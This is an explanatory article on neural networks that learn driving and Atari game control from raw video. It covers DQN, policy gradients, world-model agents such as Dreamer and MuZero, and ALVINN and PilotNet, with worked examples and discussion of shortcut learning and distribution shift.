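# Learning to drive and play games from raw video: what the networks learn and how they fail

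## What it means to learn control from raw video

A raw-video policy is a neural network that turns camera or screen images into actions, such as a steering angle or a joystick move. Its designers do not program in a description of the objects in view or how they move. Researchers have built such networks since the late 1980s, when ALVINN steered a test vehicle using images of the road. In 2013, the deep Q-network learned to play several Atari games from screen images, and in 2016 the chip maker NVIDIA introduced PilotNet, a larger steering network. Carmakers now sell driver-assistance systems built on the same principle. Even when such a network clearly works, it is often hard to tell what it has learned, which matters when the road or game differs from the one it trained on.

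### The control loop

The network works in a loop. It receives an image and computes an action, the action changes the world, and the next image shows the changed world. Suppose the loop runs five times a second and a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a van stopped in its lane 48 metres ahead. Until the car brakes, it covers three metres per pass, and the van looks slightly larger each time. Firm braking at 5 metres per second squared stops the car in 22.5 metres, so the network can wait at most eight passes before it brakes.

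An agent is the system that acts, and its policy is the function from what it observes to what it does. There are two main ways to obtain a policy.

Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error, using a numerical reward that arrives after each action. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced the deep Q-network, used the change in the game's score. Driving has no score, so designers have to invent one. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, list the usual ingredients: points for speed along the road, and penalties for straying from the lane centre or for crashing. Since an action can pay off or do damage much later, training aims at the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones usually count for less:

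Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If hitting the van loses 100 points and the collision is 16 steps away, the crash lowers the value of the present choice by about 85 points with γ at 0.99, but by less than 19 with γ at 0.9. In the second case, a few points for keeping up speed come closer to outweighing the crash.

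Behaviour cloning needs no reward. A person drives while a computer records each image xᵢ and the driver's action aᵢ. Training then adjusts the network's weights to bring its outputs close to the recorded actions, for example by making the sum of (π(xᵢ) − aᵢ)² small, where π is the policy. This sum measures how far the network's pedal position differs from the driver's, not whether the car stops short of a van ahead. Cloning suits driving because human driving data are plentiful. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that imitation of human or expert drivers is still the dominant source of training signal. Developers can also train a policy by cloning first and then refine it with reinforcement learning.

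### Two ways to build the controller

For most of the history of self-driving cars, engineers built the controller as a pipeline. In the usual design, described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), a perception module detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. A planner then works out a safe path, and a control layer converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

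In the example, the first module draws a box around the van and assigns it a speed of zero. The forecasting module predicts that the van will stay still, the planner works out how the car will slow to a stop a few metres short of it, and the control layer applies the brake. People chose the format of the data passed between modules. Tampuu and colleagues report that Stanley, which won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, an off-road race for driverless cars, ran on about thirty modules.

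The great advantage of this design is that if the car hits the van, engineers can look up whether the box was missing, the speed estimate was wrong or the plan was bad. The drawback is that somebody must foresee what the later stages will need, because those stages cannot recover information the box leaves out. Tampuu and colleagues use the example of a ball rolling into the road. In a residential street a child may follow it, so the car should slow down, while on a motorway a sudden stop could be worse than hitting the ball. The perception engineers must first decide that "ball" is a category worth detecting, and the control engineers must then set how strongly the car should avoid it in each place.

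An end-to-end system trains everything between the image and the action (or the planned path) together. At night, such a network could respond to the glow of a hidden car's headlights on a wall, which a list of object positions would leave out. Tampuu and colleagues expect training to find the most useful internal quantities by itself, given enough expert data or enough exploration. Their argument is about what the design permits, and it does not show that any particular network has found these quantities. A drawback is that the part of the network that extracts features can't be clearly separated from the part that controls, as *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* (2021) notes, so there may be no speed estimate to check after a collision.

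End-to-end systems and modular pipelines differ less in practice than in theory. In *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues point out that each module of a pipeline can itself be a deep network. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis that favours the end-to-end approach, instead equates the pipeline with hand-engineered perception features and hand-coded planning rules. Guan and colleagues call the term "end-to-end" overloaded, since many current systems described that way keep maps of occupied space, lists of object-like tokens or separate safety filters. They count a system as end-to-end if training shapes those parts around the final driving behaviour. A result about a 2016 network that mapped pixels directly to a steering angle may therefore not apply to a 2026 system that is also called end-to-end.

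### What "no hand-coded physics" excludes

When a policy learns control from raw video, programmers do not write equations of motion or collision rules for it, or supply a list of objects with positions and velocities. For example, no line of code computes a stopping distance from speed and braking force, or applies the brakes when the time to impact drops below two seconds.

The Atari network of Mnih and colleagues is a clear example of learning control from raw video. It received the video, the reward, a signal when the game ended and the set of possible actions. It had no access to the internal state of the emulator, the program that runs the game. Earlier learning methods for the same games had more help. Some subtracted the background and treated each of the 128 screen colours as a separate channel. Many Atari games give each type of object its own colour, so a colour channel is close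 to a map of where those objects are.

The environment still has physics. The emulator's code moves the ball, and real tyres grip or slide. This physics affects a policy's training only through images and rewards or, in behavioural cloning, through the choices of a driver who had learned to allow for it. Saying that a network learned control from raw video also doesn't specify what it learned. The network might come to compute something equivalent to a motion model, although nobody wrote one, or something much simpler might be enough.

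Designers do build in some assumptions, starting with the type of network. A convolutional network passes small filters, which are grids of adjustable weights, across the whole image, and each filter responds wherever its pattern appears. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that the same patterns are worth detecting anywhere in the image, so a van that drifts across the image still sets off the same filters. It also greatly reduces the number of weights the network has to learn. The first layer of the Atari network had 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels over four frames, or 4,096 weights. Connecting every pixel of the same input to each of 256 units would take over seven million.

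Mnih and colleagues also turned the images grey, shrank them from 210 by 160 pixels to 110 by 84, and cropped them to an 84-by-84 square that roughly covered the playing area. The network chose an action only on every fourth frame, and the program repeated that action on the frames between. The lasers in Space Invaders blink, and using every fourth frame made them invisible, so the researchers switched to every third frame for that game. This small change was the only one they made to the settings between games, but it depended on people who knew the lasers should be there.

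Many driving networks output a desired speed and steering angle, and a conventional, hand-written feedback controller calculates the torque or braking needed to achieve them. Such a system contains some hand-coded knowledge about the car it drives, even though it has no hand-coded model of a van in the video.

### Why one frame is not enough

A single picture of the van at 48 metres does not show how fast the van is moving. The van may be standing still or travelling at the same speed as the car. The pictures can match pixel for pixel, but the car must brake soon in the first case and can carry on in the second. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning vs Deep Q-Learning* (2019) makes the same point with Pong, a table tennis video game, where one screen shows the ball's position but not its speed or direction.

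Researchers call such a problem partially observed. The state is the set of facts that determine what can happen next, and the observation is the part that reaches the policy. For a car, Grigorescu and colleagues define the state as position, heading and velocity. If different states produce the same observation but require different actions, no policy that uses only the current observation can be right in all of them, however long it trains.

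A second frame changes this, and a little geometry shows how. Let w₁ and w₂ be the width of the van in two images taken Δt seconds apart. Width in the image is inversely proportional to distance, so at a steady closing speed the time left before contact, counted from the second image, is

Δt × w₁ / (w₂ − w₁).

If the van is 45 pixels wide at 48 metres, it is 48 pixels wide a fifth of a second later, at 45 metres. The formula gives 0.2 × 45/3, or three seconds, which is correct for 45 metres at 15 metres per second. A van moving at the car's own speed would have stayed 45 pixels wide. Nobody programs this formula into a raw-video policy, but the information is available to the network if the images are sharp enough. Shrinking both images tenfold would reduce the three-pixel difference to 0.3 of a pixel.

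The simplest way to give a network information about motion is to stack frames, which means feeding it several recent images at once. Mnih and colleagues used four. The games run at 60 frames a second and the agent received every fourth frame, so the stack covered about a fifth of a second. That is long enough to show which way a ball is moving, but it leaves out earlier events, such as a pedestrian walking behind a van two seconds ago.

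A recurrent network deals with this by carrying memory from one step to the next. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) gave such a network one frame at a time and found that it could still detect the velocity of objects on the screen. It also played a version of Pong with a flickering screen better than the ordinary deep Q-network did. But across ten flickering games memory brought no systematic improvement, and on the ordinary games the two networks' scores had few significant differences. A short stack of frames seems to have been enough for most of those games, but that is weak evidence about traffic, where a hidden pedestrian may matter several seconds later.

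Many driving networks also receive the car's own speed as a number. This supplies some of the information missing from the video but creates a new problem. Speed changes little from one moment to the next in nearly all cases, so a cloned network that must predict speed can do well by copying the number it receives. Tampuu and colleagues describe the resulting "inertia problem", in which a network that has stopped behind another car is slow to move off again.

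### Why a good score leaves the question open

There are two basic ways to test a driving policy. An open-loop test plays back recorded images and compares the network's outputs with what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the network drives on a road or in a simulator, so its actions determine which images it receives next.

A network might brake for the van three steps later than the human did. In the open-loop test, it would get three outputs wrong among hundreds, and the fourth image would show the van where the human's braking left it. In the closed-loop test, the car would by then be about a metre closer to the van than the human's car was, and travelling at 15 metres per second instead of 12. Even if it then braked as firmly as the human did, it would stop nine metres further on. A careful driver would not come that close at that speed, so the training recordings may contain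 nothing like what the camera would now record. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. The policy's own mistake causes the shift here, but fog or an unfamiliar town can also cause one. Reinforcement learning gives some protection against shifts caused by the agent's own errors, because the agent practises in the situations those errors lead to. It gives no such practice with roads or games that were absent from training.

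Even a perfect closed-loop score in the training environment doesn't show which visual cues a network relies on. Training constrains the network's outputs only on the training images, and many different functions can produce the same outputs on those images. One policy might brake for a stopped van because the van's image is growing, while another might brake because red lamps are lit low in the frame. If every stopped vehicle in the recordings had its brake lights on, the two policies would score alike, but the second would fail to brake for a van whose brake lights were broken. It would be relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't the reason the action is right.

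Mnih and colleagues met a related difficulty when they compared their deep Q-network with HyperNEAT, a method that evolves networks. HyperNEAT's best game of Space Invaders scored 1,720 points, against 1,075 for the deep Q-network's best. They reported that HyperNEAT relied heavily on finding a fixed sequence of situations that exploited the game, and they thought such strategies were unlikely to work under random disturbances, but they did not test this. They did evaluate their own agent with a random action mixed in about one step in twenty, which would disrupt a memorised list of moves. But the game's colours, speeds and layout were the same as in training, so the test could not show whether a policy tracked the ball or depended on the exact look of the screen.

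To understand what a network has learned, researchers have to look beyond its training score. Theorists calculate how much a small error in imitation can grow once the policy is in control. Experimenters change a game's colours or rules to see which changes make the network play badly, or build levels that separate the intended goal from something the network may have learned to pursue instead. Driving researchers compare test results on recorded data with performance in simulated and real driving. Others look for object positions and velocities in the network's internal activity, but it is difficult to show that the policy uses this information. Crash and incident records from deployed cars cover conditions that no experimenter thought to include, but they rarely show what the network was responding to.

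## How game-playing agents are trained from pixels

For each move the game allows, the deep Q-network estimates the return the agent would collect by making that move now and playing as well as possible afterwards. The agent then makes the move with the highest estimate. Researchers call this estimate a Q-value and write it Q(s, a), for a situation s and an action a. Most later work builds on a larger version of the 2013 network, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained on 49 Atari games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015).

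### From the screen to a Q-value

The Atari console could display only a limited number of moving objects at once, so some games draw certain objects only on even frames and others only on odd ones, which makes them flicker. To remove the flicker, the 2015 program takes the higher value of each pixel from the current frame and the one before it. As in 2013, the network receives a stack of four greyscale 84-by-84 pictures, or 28,224 numbers. Unlike in 2013, the agent also used every fourth frame in Space Invaders.

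The first layer passes 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels across the stack, moving four pixels at a time, so each filter produces a 20-by-20 grid of responses. The second layer has 64 filters of 4 by 4 and produces 9-by-9 grids, and the third has 64 filters of 3 by 3 and produces 7-by-7 grids. A fourth layer has 512 units, each connected to every cell of the third layer's grids. The final layer has one output for each legal move, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, so a single pass through the network gives the Q-values of all the moves.

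The network has about 1.7 million weights, and some 95% of them connect the grids from the last convolutional layer to the 512 units in the next layer. Each grid cell has its own weights to these units, so although a filter responds to a ball anywhere on the screen, the effect of that response on the Q-values can depend on where the ball is. The network may therefore treat the same arrangement of ball and paddle differently when it is shifted across the screen.

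### One update, with numbers

In behaviour cloning, the driver's recorded action tells the network what it should have output. Nobody knows the right Q-values in advance, so the Q-network gets its targets from a consistency condition called the Bellman equation. If Q* is the best return the agent can achieve on average, the value of an action must equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the situation that follows:

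Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next situation, and E is the average over the situations and rewards that might follow. Training replaces the unknown Q* with the network's own estimates, Q. For one recorded step, the target is y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), and training reduces the squared error (y − Q(s, a))². If the step ends the game, the target is just the reward, r.

Mnih and colleagues plotted a trained network's outputs during a rally in Pong. When the paddle had to rise to meet the ball, the value of "up" was about 0.7, while "down" fell to −0.9 because it would have lost a point. In a hypothetical update, that screen is s′, and the agent reached it by pressing "up" on the previous screen, where the network currently gives "up" a value of 0.5. Neither side scored in between, so r is 0. With γ at 0.99, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693. The −0.9 does not affect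 the target because the equation uses only the value of the best next action. The error is 0.193 and its square is about 0.037. Gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error, then moves the estimate from 0.5 towards 0.693.

The estimate rises although nobody scored. Over many steps, such updates carry the value of a point back to the screens that led up to it. The network never has to predict where the ball will go, because the next screen, s′, comes from the record of play, and researchers call this kind of learning model-free. The Pong plot shows that the trained network distinguished a saving move from a losing one in that rally, but not which pixels it used to do so.

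### Keeping the training stable

The target in this update depends on the weights that the update changes. Because consecutive screens look almost the same, raising the value of "up" on one often raises it on the next, which raises the target too. The estimates can then oscillate or grow without limit. Unlike the 2013 algorithm, the 2015 agent reduced this risk by computing its targets with a separate copy of the network, the target network, whose weights stayed fixed for a set number of updates between refreshes. Mnih and colleagues also limited the error in each update to between −1 and 1, so that one large error could not change the weights too much.

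Another difficulty is that an agent produces its own training data. If "left" currently looks best, the agent spends most of its time on the left of the screen and learns mainly about that side. A small change in its estimates can then send it to the right and change the data abruptly. Experience replay reduces this problem by storing each step as a record of the situation, action, reward and next situation. The program keeps the latest million frames of play and draws 32 records at random for each update. This mixes experience from many earlier versions of the policy, breaks up runs of near-identical frames and lets one step contribute to many updates. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post about the agent, reports a severe drop in performance with replay switched off. However, because the records are drawn at random, a rare decisive moment is no more likely to be drawn than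 a routine one.

An agent that always chose the move with the highest estimate might never try a better move that it had underrated. The program therefore made a random move with probability ε. It lowered ε from 1, which made play entirely random, to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there. This works when a few lucky moves can earn a reward, but works badly when the first reward requires a long sequence of moves. With 18 moves available, random play produces a particular run of ten about once in 3.6 trillion attempts.

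### The original results

In 2013, the agent's average score beat an expert human player's in three of seven games: Breakout (168 against 31), Enduro (470 against 368) and Pong (20 against −3). In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, it averaged 1,705 against the human's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attributed the weak results to the long-term strategy that some games require.

For the 49 games, the 2015 paper put scores on a common scale:

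100 × (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

This formula gives about 560 for Breakout and 6 for Seaquest when applied to the 2013 scores. The 2015 agent scored above 75 in 29 of the 49 games and beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods in 43. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must explore a series of rooms, its score was still close to that of random play. The human was a professional games tester with about two hours of practice per game, while the network had the equivalent of around 38 days.

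Mnih and colleagues used the same learning procedure in every game but trained a new network for each one, so the results show that the procedure was general but provide little evidence about whether any single policy was. They chose the procedure's settings through an informal search on five of the games.

Some of the play looked far-sighted. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, the agent learned to dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball behind the wall. The network's estimate of future reward rose from about 17 to about 21 just before the ball broke through. The network had learned to predict more points from something on such screens, though not necessarily from the tunnel itself.

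### A simpler learner with designed features

Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, tested the explanation that the network had discovered what matters in each game. They built a learner without a deep network. It calculates each Q-value as a weighted sum of yes-or-no features and learns only the weights. People designed the features, which were the same for every game.

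Researchers started with features that record which of the 128 colours appear in each tile of the screen, then added properties that the deep network's structure already favours. They first added relative position, so that a feature could record that a yellow pixel lay three tiles below a red one, wherever the pair was on the screen. This raised the average Pong score to 4.9, from −19.2 with the best of four older feature sets. They then captured motion by comparing the current screen with the one five frames earlier. Under a longer training schedule, this raised the Pong score from 10.9 to 18.9. Finally, the program grouped neighbouring pixels of one colour into "blobs", a crude form of object detection, and the Pong score reached 20.1 out of a possible 21. Blobs nearly doubled the score in Q*bert, a game of hopping between cubes, but halved it in Asterix, perhaps because they merged separate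 objects.

A fair comparison with the deep Q-network was impossible because the 2015 paper reported only one training run per game, and more runs would have required too much computation. Liang and colleagues ran their own, simpler learner 24 times on each game. Its middle-ranked run beat the deep network's score in 21 of 49 games. That run passed 75% of the human score in 20 games, while the deep network did so in 29. The best run beat the deep network in 32 games, but picking the best of 24 overstates the simple learner's performance. The deep network's published scores were also favorable, since they came from the best weights found at any point in training. Liang and colleagues judged their learner competitive but probably slightly worse overall.

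The experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests that much of the deep network's performance came from assumptions built into its structure: that small patterns, relative positions and recent motion matter. The particular features it learned for each game may have mattered less. Similar scores do not show that the network computed the same things as the designed features, and it did much better in Breakout, which Liang and colleagues attributed to its view of the whole screen. The blob features also depend on Atari's flat colours. A van in a camera image has shadows, windows and reflections, so success in Atari is weak evidence that designed features would do as well on a road.

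### Policy gradients and later Atari agents

Having one network output per move suits a joystick but not a steering wheel, which can be turned to any angle within its range. Policy-gradient methods instead have the network output the policy itself, as a probability for each move or, for steering, a range of likely angles. Training makes an action more probable if it led to a better return than expected. A second network or output, called the critic, estimates the expected return. If the critic predicted 0.2 and the return was 1, the difference of 0.8 determines how strongly the update raises that action's probability. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports success with such an actor-critic method in continuous motor control and in navigating random 3D mazes from images. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI introduced in 2017, uses each batch of play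 for several updates but removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from what it was when the agent played. DeepMind's IMPALA (2018) collects experience on many machines at once. Their copies of the policy lag slightly behind the one being trained, so IMPALA reweights the experience to correct for the lag.

Other researchers kept Q-values but fixed weaknesses in the original method. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook, devotes a chapter to these successors. The Bellman target uses the maximum of several estimates, which tends to be one that is too high by chance. Double DQN addresses this bias by choosing the action with one network and estimating its value with another. Prioritised replay draws surprising steps more often, multi-step targets count several real rewards before relying on an estimate, and distributional methods predict the spread of possible returns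 as well as the average. An agent called Rainbow combined these and other changes. DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) added memory and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which helps when random moves almost never earn a reward. It learned a family of policies that balanced exploration and score differently, and a controller chose among them during training. Agent57 was the first agent to pass the standard human baseline in all 57 games of the usual Atari set. Like the deep Q-network, it trained from scratch on each game, so these results don't show how well it would play an altered version.

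### Agents that learn a model of the game

The agents described so far can choose good actions without predicting the next screen. Other agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action, and use it to practise or plan. These models are trained to predict different things, so training encourages them to retain different information.

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built an agent called World Models from separately trained parts, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as a vision encoder, a memory and a controller. The encoder compresses each frame into a short list of numbers from which a decoder can rebuild the picture. The memory predicts the next compressed frame. The controller chooses actions and is trained on the returns from sequences that the model generates. Training the encoder to rebuild pictures favors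 keeping whatever fills many pixels. A two-by-two-pixel ball fills only 4 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84-by-84 frame, so losing it adds little to the reconstruction error even though the game depends on it.

DeepMind's MuZero (2019) plans with a learned model that does not predict future images. It converts recent frames into an internal state, and a learned function predicts the next state and the reward from that state and a possible action. Another function estimates the value of each state and gives each move a probability based on how promising it is. Before acting, MuZero uses these functions to search through many possible sequences of moves. Training compares the predicted rewards with those received, the values with later returns, and the move probabilities with the results of the search. It does not directly require the internal states to match any screen, keep scenery that never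 affects these predictions, or represent objects and motion in a form that a person would recognise.

The Dreamer agents, led by Danijar Hafner, lie between these two designs. They train the encoder and memory together and practise on compressed states. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) sets out the parts of the third version, DreamerV3:

| Part | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | Previous memory, compressed frame and action | Updated memory h |
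| Encoder | Memory and current frame | Compressed frame z |
| Dynamics predictor | Memory alone | Prediction of z |
| Reward predictor | Memory and z | Predicted reward |
| Continuation predictor | Memory and z | Whether the game continues |
| Decoder | Memory and z | Reconstructed frame |

The dynamics predictor lets the agent practice without the game. During real play, the encoder computes z from the frame. An imagined sequence has no frames, so the agent uses the predicted z instead. Training therefore pushes the prediction and the encoder's output closer together, and also reduces errors in the reconstructed frame, the reward and the continuation signal.

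*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes the training loop, in which the agent plays the game and stores its experience in a replay memory. Sequences from this memory are used to update the world model. The model then generates imagined sequences, on which a critic learns to predict returns and an actor, the part that chooses actions, learns to increase them. The improved actor goes back to the game and collects new experience. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains that the imagined sequences consist of compressed states, so the actor improves without the program drawing any frames. An actor trained this way can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

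*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings or a specially designed sequence of easier tasks. Getting a diamond in this block-building game takes many steps of gathering materials and making tools, and every game takes place in a new random world. The paper also tested the effect of stopping either the reward and value signals or the frame-reconstruction signal from shaping the model's internal states. Performance relied mostly on the world model's own objective of predicting and reconstructing the video, which uses no reward.

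Dreamer-style agents may not need a decoder to rebuild pixels. *Dreamer-CDP* and *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) both describe versions without one, which learn by predicting compressed representations of the frames. Other variants change the memory. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares DreamerV3, which uses a recurrent network, with a version that uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models.

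Dreamer 4, from September 2025, appears to be the newest numbered version. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it to play Minecraft entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with no practice in the game (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). In the first of three training phases, one network learns to compress video, and a second learns to predict the next compressed frames from past frames and actions. In the second phase, the second network also learns to predict the players' actions (behaviour cloning) and the rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining logs or making a pickaxe. In the third, the policy practises inside the model by reinforcement learning and is penalised for straying too far from the cloned policy.

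If the part of the model that predicts frames could use the task label, it might predict that a diamond will appear because the player was looking for one, whatever the player did. Hafner and colleagues therefore blocked the task information from reaching that part, so that only actions could directly affect its predictions.

The agent played 1,000 hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, while a cloned policy based on a pretrained vision-language model made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The agent completed the full task, finding diamonds, in only 0.7%, or about seven games. Practice inside the world model clearly improved on cloning, and the gain was larger for the harder items.

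People also tried 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, by playing inside the model. They completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model tested. The model could draw on only 9.6 seconds of past video, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed without cause.

Hafner and colleagues also found that their model could predict the effects of actions in places it had seen only in videos without recorded actions. They trained it on video from all three of Minecraft's dimensions but included actions only for the Overworld, which has forests and deserts. In the other two, the Nether and the End, its action-dependent predictions scored 76% on one measure of image quality, where 0% is the score of a model trained with no actions and 100% is the score of a model trained with all of them. When they left out the Nether videos, so that the model had never seen that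 dimension, its predictions there were poor.

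## How driving policies are trained from camera video

Most driving policies start by imitating recordings of people driving, a method called behaviour cloning. Learning by trial and error, as Atari agents do, would cause too many crashes on public roads. Good drivers stay close to the middle of the lane, so the recordings rarely show how to return there after a mistake. Developers have added artificial examples of recovery since ALVINN, and later systems differ largely in how they produce them.

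### ALVINN

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its 1,217 inputs were 960 pixels from a 30-by-32 video picture, 256 values from a laser range finder, and one value indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous picture. The inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs: 45 for steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and one for the road's relative brightness. The network had about 37,000 weights.

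The correct steering direction was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. Suppose the van is on a straight road, parallel to it and half a metre right of centre. The arc that reaches the centre seven metres ahead bends left with a radius of (7² + 0.5²) / (2 × 0.5), or about 49 metres. A picture taken from that position, paired with that curve, is a training example of how to return to the centre.

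Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 road images drawn by a program, with varied positions, angles and lighting, so no driver had to go off-centre to produce them. On new simulated images, its output was within two steering units of the correct one about 90% of the time. It then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through woods, in sunny autumn weather. A conventional image-processing program had recently driven the same course with similar accuracy at twice the speed, on a faster computer. That program had taken many months to develop, while the network trained in half an hour.

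The network could have learned to copy the brightness input to the brightness output without using the picture, because the road rarely changes from lighter to darker than its surroundings between two pictures. Pomerleau prevented this by feeding random values into the brightness input early in training, until the network had learned to determine brightness from the picture.

Drawing convincing motorways and off-road tracks would have required a much more complex program, so in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* Pomerleau trained a smaller network, with 960 inputs, five hidden units and 30 outputs, on about five minutes of live driving by a person. The computer made 14 extra copies of each camera image, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to six degrees. It changed the steering label of each copy so that the van would return to the point the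 driver was heading for. To keep a long straight road from filling the training set with similar examples, it stored only 200 examples and replaced old ones with new ones that had similar steering directions. Networks trained this way drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, for up to half a mile.

The network drove well in one direction along a dirt road with a ditch on the right, but swerved from side to side on the way back, when the ditch was on the left. Pomerleau examined its hidden units and found that it had learned only weak detectors for the road itself and relied heavily on the ditch. The shifted copies of the training images could not have prevented this, because the ditch moved with the road in every copy.

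People still wrote the geometry for shifting the images and the rule for combining two networks, one that followed the road and one that used the range finder to avoid obstacles. Under that rule, the road-following network steered unless the obstacle-avoidance network output a sharp turn.

### PilotNet

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) applied the same approach with a convolutional network and much more data. By late March 2016, they had collected about 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey, by day and night and in clear, foggy, snowy and rainy weather. They kept only footage where the driver stayed in a lane, sampled it at ten frames a second, and included extra footage of curves so that the network would not favour driving straight.

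The recording car had three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras showed roughly what the centre camera would have seen if the car had been off-centre. To simulate other shifts and rotations, a program warped the picture from the nearest camera, treating everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. The steering label was 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because r is infinite when the car drives straight, while 1/r is zero. For each altered picture, the program changed the label to one that would return the car to its proper position and direction within two seconds.

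PilotNet had no hand-written rules for finding lanes, but its training examples of recovering from mistakes came from hand-written geometry that assumed the ground was flat. This assumption distorts anything that stands up from the road, such as a pole or another car. Bojarski and his co-authors thought in 2016 that these distortions did little harm to training.

In a test on a small wheeled robot, the network's abilities closely followed its training examples. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) report that an early network trained with shifted but not rotated pictures kept to a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. Adding rotated pictures with corrected labels solved the problem.

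The network had nine layers: a fixed one that normalised the image, five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It had about 250,000 weights, roughly a seventh as many as the 2015 Atari network. When driving, it computed each steering command from a single frame from the centre camera, so it had no direct information about motion. The car's conventional adaptive cruise control set the speed, so the network did not have to control braking.

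Before road tests, the researchers ran the network on about three hours of recorded driving. A simulator warped each recorded frame to match wherever the network had steered. If the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. They assumed that a real takeover would last six seconds and calculated

autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 / elapsed seconds) × 100.

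For ten interventions in 600 seconds, the formula deducts 60 seconds, which gives a score of 90%. A score of 90% therefore means a person would have to take over once a minute. The formula also counts every intervention equally, whether the car was drifting towards an empty verge or an oncoming lorry.

In road tests, Bojarski and colleagues measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns. It was about 98% on a typical drive from their office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands. If each takeover by the human driver lasted six seconds, there was about one every five minutes. The car also drove ten miles of a divided highway without a takeover.

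By 2020, the network produced a path instead of a steering command. The path was a line of points up to 100 metres ahead, and a separate controller steered the car along it. Bojarski and colleagues reported an average of about 500 km of highway driving between takeovers, up from about 10 km for early versions. The figure excludes places where highways split or merge.

### A network that followed the distortions

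In mid-2019, new versions of PilotNet kept improving in the simulator while their driving on real roads became less stable. The simulator tests accidentally included some recordings of lane changes, and networks trained only to stay in a lane copied the lane changes perfectly. This gave the researchers a clue to the problem.

The simulator's warping caused this, because it distorted the picture more the further the simulated car moved from the recorded path. A network could therefore score well by steering to remove the distortion, which took it along the path the human had driven. A real road has no such distortion to follow. The effect appeared even with artificial images of flat scenes, where no poles could bend, so the networks may have used traces in the pixels that people can't see.

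To measure how much a network copies the driver's position in the lane, Bojarski and colleagues recorded the same highway twice, once with the driver close to the left edge of the lane and once close to the right. The score is 0% if the network holds the same position in simulations of both drives, as it should if it follows the road, and 100% if it copies the driver's offsets. If the driver was a metre off-centre each time and the network settles half a metre off-centre on the same side, the score is 50%.

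Networks trained on the human driver's path often scored above 50%, but the scores fell below 5% when the networks were trained on lane centres marked by people. Human drivers wander within the lane, typically by about 20 centimetres, so with these labels the amount of distortion no longer matched the correction the network had to make.

### Choosing a way at a junction

At a fork, ALVINN's outputs could have two peaks, one for each branch, and the steering often switched back and forth between them. A network with a single steering output, trained to minimize squared error, would instead average the two branches. If half the recorded drivers went left at a curvature of 1/r = −0.02 and half went right at 0.02, the output with the smallest error would be zero, which points the car at the divider.

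Conditional imitation gives the policy a navigation command as well as the image. Training reduces the sum of (π(xᵢ, cᵢ) − aᵢ)², where cᵢ is a command such as "turn left". Drivers who went left and drivers who went right now have different commands, so training no longer favors averaging their actions. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. One of its designs has a separate set of final layers for each command.

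The 2020 version of PilotNet has a similar arrangement. It has a separate copy of its last four layers for each manoeuvre and produces seven paths at once. One stays in the lane, four cover the first and second halves of a lane change to either side, and two take the left or right branch of a split. An external navigation system then selects a path, and so decides whether to change lanes. Commands still leave some choices open, such as which side of a parked van to pass on.

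### Reinforcement learning in a real car

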